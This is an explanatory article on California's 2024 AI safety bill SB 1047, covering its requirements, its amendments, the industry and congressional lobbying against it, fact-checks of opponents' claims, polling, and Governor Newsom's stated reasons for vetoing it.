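# Newsom's 2024 veto of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and the tech industry's lobbying against it

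## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it reach the governor?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, where "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Congress had passed no comparable law. Because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, a California law would have set rules for much of the American industry.

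Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape it and argued for it in the legislature. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research non-profit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI.

### Which models, and which harms

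The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps on the chips) and more than $100 million worth of computing, at average cloud prices when training began. The bill also defined a computing cluster as one that can perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. If cheaper chips allowed a model to reach 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, the law would not have covered it.

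SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute threshold by January 2027 and every year after. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. One of the main disputes over the bill was whether a model's size and cost are good measures of how dangerous it is.

Separate thresholds applied to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on further data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer with duties of its own only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Smaller modifications left the duties with the original developer, who had to test in advance for what others might turn the model into. Read literally, though, the bill counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had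 cost more than $10 million, so copies with cheaper fine-tuning were neither covered models nor derivatives. This looks like a drafting error, since the testing duty covered modifications of every size.

The precautions were to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the dangerous information elsewhere.

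### What developers had to do

The duties would have begun before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training run, the model, and any derivatives to the extent it controlled them. The bill also required a written safety and security protocol setting out the developer's safeguards, its tests for critical harm, and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

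The bill held developers to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court asks what a sensible person in the same position would have done. It prescribed no particular tests or safeguards. Four considerations were relevant, though none was conclusive: how good the protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Because of the comparison with other companies, a protocol that passed in one year might have looked careless a few years later if competitors had improved theirs.

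SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests. It would have banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would not have needed state approval before a release, but they would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days after the model first came into use and once a year after that.

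From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to have an outside auditor examine its compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set by training that make up the model) or a model acting autonomously, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even about a model too small for the rest of the law to cover. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the cloud company would have had to establish who the customer was and what the computing was for.

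### Enforcement, the Board and CalCompute

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation. A court could impose civil penalties on a developer for breaking its safety duties only if there had been actual death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, on or after 1 January 2026. Penalties were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, so if a model had cost $100 million to train, its developer would have faced at most $10 million and then $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and could ask for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) before any harm occurred.

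The Government Operations Agency would have written the compute thresholds, binding rules for auditors and non-binding safety guidance, all subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and cybersecurity. The legislature's leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

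CalCompute was a plan for a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, to give researchers and start-ups access to computing that only large companies could afford. The bill would have set up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and estimate its cost, but not to build it, and even the consortium depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### From February to August

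The text that reached Newsom was much softer than the one Wiener had introduced on 7 February. The early version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes it, created a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. This was the Frontier Model Division. The legislature's list of actions, which FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces, gives the votes at each stage:

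| Date (2024) | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
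| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |

The bill met almost no opposition in the legislature until July, but opposition grew over the summer while Wiener was making concessions. In June the California State Assembly's privacy committee had proposed placing the Frontier Model Division under a board, requiring outside audits from 2028, and removing an exemption for models that developers could show were harmless. The Appropriations Committee made larger changes on 15 August, which Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, helped shape.

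Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had told the legislature that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company wanted him to remove penalties in cases without harm or imminent risk, the Frontier Model Division, customer checks by cloud companies, and any mention of perjury or other criminal terms. Wiener conceded on the penalties, the Division and perjury but kept the customer checks.

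Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the other amendments in the same package. The most consequential replaced "reasonable assurance", under which a developer had to be able to vouch for a model's safety, with "reasonable care". Another permanently fixed the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, so that no agency could lower it. Calvin was a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups and presents every change as an improvement, but the list agrees with the enrolled text. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reports the change to reasonable care and new protections for open-source models.

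Some of the August changes favoured the companies, but others made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, rather than only file them with the Division. The rules for auditors became binding, and the final text moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's view of the amended bill in a letter to Newsom on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". He counted the duty to have a safety protocol and be honest about it as a benefit. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had similar policies, he wrote, but some competitors had none, and nothing stopped any company from misleading the public about its own. He objected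 that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, that the new audit rules were ambiguous, and that the incident deadlines were too short. On injunctions, Calvin answered that California courts grant them only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Amodei expected the remaining burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint, but he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

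### The final votes and the governor's choice

The legislature amended the bill once more on 22 August, and the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Seven Democrats voted no and two Republicans voted yes. The legislature's record gives the final Senate vote as 30–9. Some news reports give the Assembly vote as 41–9, which was an interim count; a bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly. Others give final results of 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate.

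The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He had until 30 September to veto it, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). In California, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 one day before the deadline.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The Senate had passed the bill with 30 votes, three more than an override requires. The Assembly had passed it with 48, six too few, although 15 members had not voted. The bill's list of actions ends with the veto awaiting consideration in the Senate and shows no override vote.

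### Lobbying, capture and manufactured doubt

Arguments about why the bill failed tend to conflate lobbying, regulatory capture and manufactured doubt. Lobbying is communication meant to influence public officials' decisions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the legal means by which an industry may bend regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because of industry influence on policymakers. The working definition of manufactured doubt in *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) is the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for money.

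Lobbying is an activity, and it can be honest and even useful. Anthropic's letters were lobbying, and the bill survived them. Capture is a result, and anyone who alleges it has to show both that the outcome was bad for the public and that industry influence produced it. A company manufactures doubt when it misstates the evidence, however hard it lobbies and whether or not it changes any votes.

The classic theory of capture concerned established firms that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues use the term more widely, to include lobbying that weakens or prevents rules, and most of the AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 worried about regulation that was too weak or absent. Under this definition, a veto could count as capture. But most of the same experts did not think American AI policy had been captured by then, and Wei and colleagues warn against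 making the accusation while a debate is ongoing. Birhane and colleagues use a looser standard. They found 249 instances of "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, in 100 news articles, but did not try to establish how far capture had occurred, so their count may include attempts that failed.

Manufactured doubt is the hardest of the three to prove because it depends on intent, which Goldberg and Vandenberg concede cannot always be determined. Their model case is the tobacco industry, which prolonged a scientific controversy about smoking for decades. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) see a similar danger in calls to delay AI regulation until there is more evidence, and cite Newsom's veto message as one example. They also warn against treating everyone who makes such calls as a single group. People who sincerely find the evidence thin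 will use much the same words as those who only want to delay regulation.

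## Who fought the bill, and were their claims about it true?

Most of the AI industry opposed SB 1047, along with its investors, trade associations and, by August, several prominent Democrats in Congress. The most vocal opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in nearly 100 AI companies. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview the firm published on 19 June, its partner Anjney Midha urged listeners to call their Assembly members and ask for a no vote. Within days, an open letter warned of a "chilling effect" on investment and small business, according to Fortune (2024). The firm also hired Jason Kinney, an associate of Newsom's, to lobby him for a veto, freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect, citing Fast Company. Newsom had broken the state's COVID rules at Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant.

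Y Combinator, an incubator that funds about 500 start-ups a year, organised founders against the bill. On 21 June it sent legislators a letter with more than 140 signatures, as Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported. In late July its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, invited every AI founder in Wiener's district to its San Francisco headquarters. More than 100 came, along with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Lowe wrote a memo of the founders' complaints and circulated it in Sacramento, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe*. After the bill passed, Lowe persuaded the incubator's chief executive, Garry Tan, to ask Newsom for a veto, which Tan did on 26 September. Both firms said they spoke for "little tech", though both had invested in OpenAI.

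The large companies mostly wrote letters. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Meta objected in a letter, quoted in Fortune (2024), that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". OpenAI came out against the bill in August. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

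Trade associations also asked Newsom to veto the bill. On 6 September CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, sent him a veto request on behalf of 14 organisations. They included TechNet, which represents large technology companies, and the National Venture Capital Association, which sent its own request six days later (NVCA (2024)). Anthropic, a TechNet member, had just told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and TechFreedom joined a separate coalition letter, announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

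### The Democrats in Congress

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill, which the Assembly had not yet passed. They were led by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and included Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reported their arguments that methods for measuring and reducing AI risk were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected deepfakes and disinformation. A day later Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

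The eight wrote before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee softened the bill later that day. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again, this time to the Speaker of the Assembly. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" and supported the public reporting, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but still wanted the legislature to reject the bill.

The opponents began to cite one another. Pelosi's statement relied on the House members' letter and on an op-ed by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI's letter of 21 August cited Pelosi and the House members, and CalChamber's letter ended by quoting Pelosi. By September several distinguished people had endorsed the same few arguments, and their endorsements looked more independent than they were.

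### Four claims and the text in force

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, so a claim that was wrong in September may have been fair in May. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the Washington think tank Brookings, examined the four most common claims with those amendments in mind.

Midha wrongly told a16z's audience that the bill "requires developers to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill at the time required reasonable assurance, which under its own wording "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had earlier made a narrower complaint about an exemption for models that developers could show to be harmless. The exemption was hard to qualify for, but it was optional, and developers that did not qualify could comply with the ordinary duties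 instead. In August Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, but CalChamber still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" in September.

Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means stating something you know to be false, so an honest misjudgement about a model would not have been a crime. Wiener (2024) made this point to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

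The claim that the bill could send people to jail had some basis, because an executive who lied in a certificate could have been jailed for perjury. The Senate Appropriations Committee put the cost to counties at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to From the New World's *Block SB 1047*. The written introduction to Midha's interview correctly described the penalty as one for misrepresenting a model's capabilities, but Midha then spoke of founders who would "risk jail time or financial ruin" merely by advancing the technology. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

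The claim that the full shutdown requirement would end open-source AI is the hardest to judge. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the company cannot switch off the copies, so requiring it to be able to would have amounted to a ban on open release. An amendment of 20 June limited the duty for derivatives of a model, which included unmodified copies, to those "controlled by a developer". But the same provision also covered "a covered model", without that limit. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the amendment had made the exception for open models "crystal clear". A month later a16z's lawyers pointed out the gap. Their objection was reasonable, since Brookings found the wording ambiguous until the last amendments, in August, added the missing qualification. Li's op-ed appeared on 6 August, before that change, but anyone who repeated the claim in September could no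 longer point to the ambiguity.

Liability for harm did give open-source developers a separate reason to worry. Brookings notes that determined users could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was a failure of reasonable care. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley said compliance would remain "a significant burden" for open-source developers even after the amendments. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that developers who had tested a model properly could still be liable for what others built with it. The bill could well have discouraged the open release of the most powerful models through this liability, rather than through the shutdown clause.

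Finally, opponents claimed that SB 1047 covered start-ups. The bill originally had only a compute threshold, which smaller companies might have crossed as chips became cheaper. Wiener had added the $100 million cost threshold by the time of Midha's interview. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in its letter of 2 August that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million. But a company can raise that much without spending it on computing for a single model, and one that did spend it that way would not be small in any ordinary sense.

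The letter also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The clause it quoted set no minimum cost, but it did set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm could name only three models that had used that much in their entire training. A start-up's fine-tuning would therefore have been covered only if it used as much computing as the industry's leaders had needed to build their models from scratch. By mid-August Wiener had also exempted developers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Brookings also found that a16z had misread the definition of "developer" when it argued that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model.

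Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly. CalChamber predicted that they would lose access to the newest models if large developers released fewer of them. This is a forecast about the market, so it can't be checked against the bill's text.

Wiener misdescribed the bill too. In his letter of 1 July, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the bill before August allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener's description was closer to the version he agreed to six weeks later, at Anthropic's request, than to the July text.

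### Objections that did not depend on misreading the bill

Several objections hold up better, including that nobody yet knew how to do what the bill required. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that the standards, benchmarks and tests it relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", and a16z added that auditors would have no agreed measures to audit against. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argued that if leading researchers disagree about how to protect a model, a small team can hardly certify that its own protections are "appropriate". The bill dealt with this by letting developers write their own protocols and judging them partly by what their competitors did. That is easier to accept if one expects a legal requirement to make the science mature than if one expects the science to mature first. Lovely noted that the companies urging patience about rules were not waiting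 to build more powerful models.

Andreessen Horowitz made other serious points in its August letter, along with weak ones. The firm predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk in their certificates, which would make the documents useless to regulators, and it cited research on overlong financial disclosures. It also argued that American law usually regulates a technology when a company offers it to the public, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began.

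Its constitutional argument had two parts. First, a state may not burden interstate commerce far out of proportion to the local benefit. Second, courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and nothing in the bill limited it to companies that did business in California, although Wiener had said it applied to exactly those companies. The firm concluded that developers could avoid the law by leaving California. That weakens the first part of the argument, because a law that companies can avoid by leaving is less of a burden on the other 49 states. But the bill's failure to require a link to California was a drafting weakness, and it would have given a court some basis for ruling against the law.

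OpenAI (2024) argued for federal rules because chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security and the expertise is in federal agencies. If states competed for the few people who understand these risks, it said, both levels of government would be worse staffed. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He said he too would have preferred a federal law, so the disagreement was about whether to wait for one. The letter gave little reason to expect one soon. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have backed a federal safety institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have set safety duties for developers.

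Lofgren and Eshoo argued that a model released openly in another state would still reach California over the internet, so they preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed to make weapons. They also feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would come to dominate the rule-making.

### Lovely's reporting, and the question of motive

Much of what is known about the campaign comes from Lovely, who covered the bill full-time for nearly three months and wanted it to pass. His Jacobin article on the veto, *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, blamed a pressure campaign "that puts us all in danger". His book about the AI industry, *Obsolete*, was due out in September 2026. His sympathies are a reason to check his inferences, but most of the facts he reports can be verified.

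*Lies and deception*, by Lovely and the journalist Shakeel Hashim, compared a16z's statements with the bill and traced how they spread to Li, the House members and Pelosi. The article also identified an error in the House letter, which said that companies would have to follow voluntary federal guidance that did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. Hashim and Lovely named Dean Ball and Timothy Lee as critics who had argued in good faith.

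Their word "lies" applies only if the speakers knew their claims were false, and the same is true of manufactured doubt. The evidence of that falls short for the shutdown claim, because the bill's text was unclear before the last amendments. It is stronger for the jail claim. In reply to Wiener's letter, a16z's chief legal officer conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but still warned that executives might face prosecution for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". Having just acknowledged the legal test, the firm could not credibly claim ignorance of it. Neither a16z nor its partner Martin Casado answered the journalists' request for comment.

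Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that a16z had recently backed Li's billion-dollar AI start-up. Li's op-ed in Fortune, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), did not mention this. It presented her as an eminent scientist, as did CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* the next day. Li and Fortune should have disclosed the investment, but the investment does not show that Li's opinion was insincere, and plenty of academics without such funding shared it.

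Lovely also used data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, to examine the 20 largest contributors over the careers of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. AI companies and investors accounted for more than $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill accounted for another $1.5 million. The combined $4.2 million was close to half of what the three had received from their top 20 contributors. Google accounted for nearly $1 million of it.

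That amount is a smaller share of all their donations, because the calculation counts only their top 20 donors. The figures include gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom were probably constituents, since all three members represented parts of Silicon Valley. They also go back long before SB 1047 and cover only three of the eight signatories. The donations show a long relationship with the industry, but they don't show why anyone signed the letter.

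Pelosi's opposition raised similar suspicions. Her household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia shares and options, and people expected Wiener to run for her seat, perhaps against her daughter. Her spokesperson told Lovely, who was reporting for The Guardian, that Pelosi owned no stocks herself and had no part in the transactions. Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

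### The supporters' campaign and the polls

The supporters were organised too. More than 110 current and former employees of the leading AI companies endorsed the bill, which most of their employers opposed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large models, called it "a tough call" but backed the bill in late August. Support also came from Hollywood in September, when Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Supporters made more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office that month, according to *SB 1047 Was Vetoed, But Public Commentary Now Can Assist*. They also had a wealthy backer in Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that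 funded the Center for AI Safety, as Fortune (2024) noted.

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on the question:

| Poll (2024) | How the question put it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Arguments from both sides | 59% for, 20% against |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | Follow-up survey | 65% for |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | Arguments against only | 28% for, 46% against |
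| AI Policy Institute, late August | Follow-up survey | 70% for |
| Sympathetic pollster with an opponent, September | Opponent helped test the arguments against | 62% for |

In its question, the Chamber told respondents that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". It did not mention catastrophic harm or the $100 million threshold. It correctly said that the bill would create a new state agency, but Wiener had removed the agency from the bill by the time the Chamber publicised the result.

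The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and the wording of its question was not neutral either. It described the bill as making developers liable for catastrophes if they "did not take appropriate precautions", which is hard to disagree with. But the question also included the objections that the bill might drive companies out of California and harm small and open-source developers most. The September poll is the best evidence that support for the bill did not depend on a sympathetic pollster choosing the opposing arguments.

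It is less clear how much people cared. In the full July results, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, 52 per cent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14 per cent wanted him to veto it and 34 per cent were not sure. When asked about their own vote, 47 per cent said a state legislator's support for the bill would make no difference.

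## Do Newsom's stated reasons or the lobbying explain the veto?

Neither Newsom's stated reasons nor the lobbying explains the veto by itself. His main stated objection, that SB 1047 left out small models, is hard to reconcile with what he said before the veto and with the law he signed a year later. But the evidence that lobbying changed his mind is circumstantial, and he had resisted other technology bills before.

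### The veto message

Newsom (2024) gave the Senate three objections. He argued that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. The law might therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science", including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which he did not define.

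Newsom conceded a great deal to Wiener. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting and wanted safety protocols, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in national security. Here he disagreed with OpenAI and the House Democrats, who had wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. He did not repeat the claims about jail or the shutdown requirement.

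On the same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) listed 17 bills on generative AI that Newsom had signed in the previous 30 days. One of them, SB 896, required the state's emergency services office to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. Newsom therefore took catastrophic risk seriously enough to have the state study it, but he would not yet impose duties on developers.

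### Size and cost as measures of danger

The bill's two training thresholds, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, applied together. For example, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If cloud companies charge $2 per chip-hour when training begins, the run costs about $139 million, and the bill would have covered the model as soon as training passed 10^26 operations. If they charge $1, the run costs about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered the model. The cost reaches $100 million at about $1.44 per chip-hour.

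This answers the fear that cheaper chips would soon bring small firms under the law. It also supports Newsom's objection, because the $69 million model is just as dangerous as the $139 million one. The state agency could not have corrected this, because it had no power to change the cost threshold.

How much this matters depends on how closely training compute tracks what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that such thresholds rely on scaling laws, which describe how models predictably perform better when trained with more compute. But they also list ways to get the same performance with less training. A developer that builds on an existing model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, which would reduce the $139 million in the example to about $14 million. A developer can also let the finished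 model compute for longer when it answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at that stage usually makes up for using about 100 times less in training.

Later evidence has strengthened Newsom's point. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) tested distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A student with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 86 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. A conventional model with 235 billion parameters scored 85.7 per cent, after using nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. That ratio seems to leave out the compute that went into the teacher. A mathematics exam is also a poor test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and among conventionally trained models, more compute still generally meant higher scores. But the *International AI Safety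 Report 2026* also finds that developers with modest resources can increasingly build powerful systems, and that researchers have produced highly capable models by distillation with as few as 1,000 examples.

A model trained on another model's outputs needs a strong model to learn from, so new dangerous abilities would probably appear first in expensive models, which SB 1047 would have required developers to test. But the bill defined "derivatives" as copies of covered models, so a model trained only on another model's outputs would not have counted as a derivative. A small model trained from the start for one dangerous task, such as designing toxins, would also not need a stronger model to learn from.

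According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Training spread across many small clusters threatens the first condition, and distillation threatens the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

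Compute still has practical advantages for a regulator. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and detectable, and that it depends on chips from a handful of manufacturers. A developer can also estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Casper and colleagues argue that until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies. They add that setting a threshold too low does little harm if it triggers only paperwork.

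Newsom's claim about small models was therefore reasonable in 2024 and looks better now. But it is less convincing as a reason for a veto, because a threshold that misses some dangerous models can still cover others, and the remedy would be to add a test for those it misses.

### Did Newsom want small models covered?

The bill's supporters did not believe Newsom vetoed it because it spared small models. Scott Alexander, who tells their side on his blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the constituency for rejecting SB 1047 on those grounds "is zero". Opponents had demanded that the bill spare small companies, and supporters had gladly agreed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thought it made sense to single out the most expensive models, partly because this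 kept the market open to start-ups. Mowshowitz found only one commentator, Dean Ball, who accepted even part of Newsom's explanation as sincere.

The critics questioned Newsom's sincerity, but their reply does not settle whether small models can be dangerous. His complaints were also less contradictory than the critics claimed, because a law can burden the wrong companies and still fail to cover the dangerous ones.

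Newsom's conduct is harder to explain. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be changed. He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the legislature. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same weekend, he said he had offered its backers several amendments, according to the Los Angeles Times. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 had. He may have believed what he wrote about small models, but it probably did not decide the veto.

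### Where a model is used

Newsom also wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was misleading because the bill's duties concerned critical harm and fell on the model's developer. A company that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under it.

The objection reflects a real disagreement about whether to regulate the developer or the user. Rules on use work for a hospital or a bank, which the state can identify and inspect, but they work badly against the people SB 1047 was meant to stop. Alexander asked whether a terrorist group that adapted a published model could be expected to follow California's regulations. Mowshowitz argued that nobody can confine a general-purpose model to approved functions once its weights are public.

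Some of the bill's opponents disliked Newsom's alternative too. Ball warned that rules for every use could become far heavier than rules for a few developers, and pointed out that one of Newsom's orders already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

### The demand for evidence

Serious academics have defended the case for waiting. In an article discussed by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Li, argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to classify the ways AI could cause harm and measure how much it adds to each risk beyond existing technology. Policymakers would then work out which responses suited which conditions. This approach is attractive because a law aimed at the wrong risk wastes effort and may leave the real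 one untouched. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, arguing that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI.

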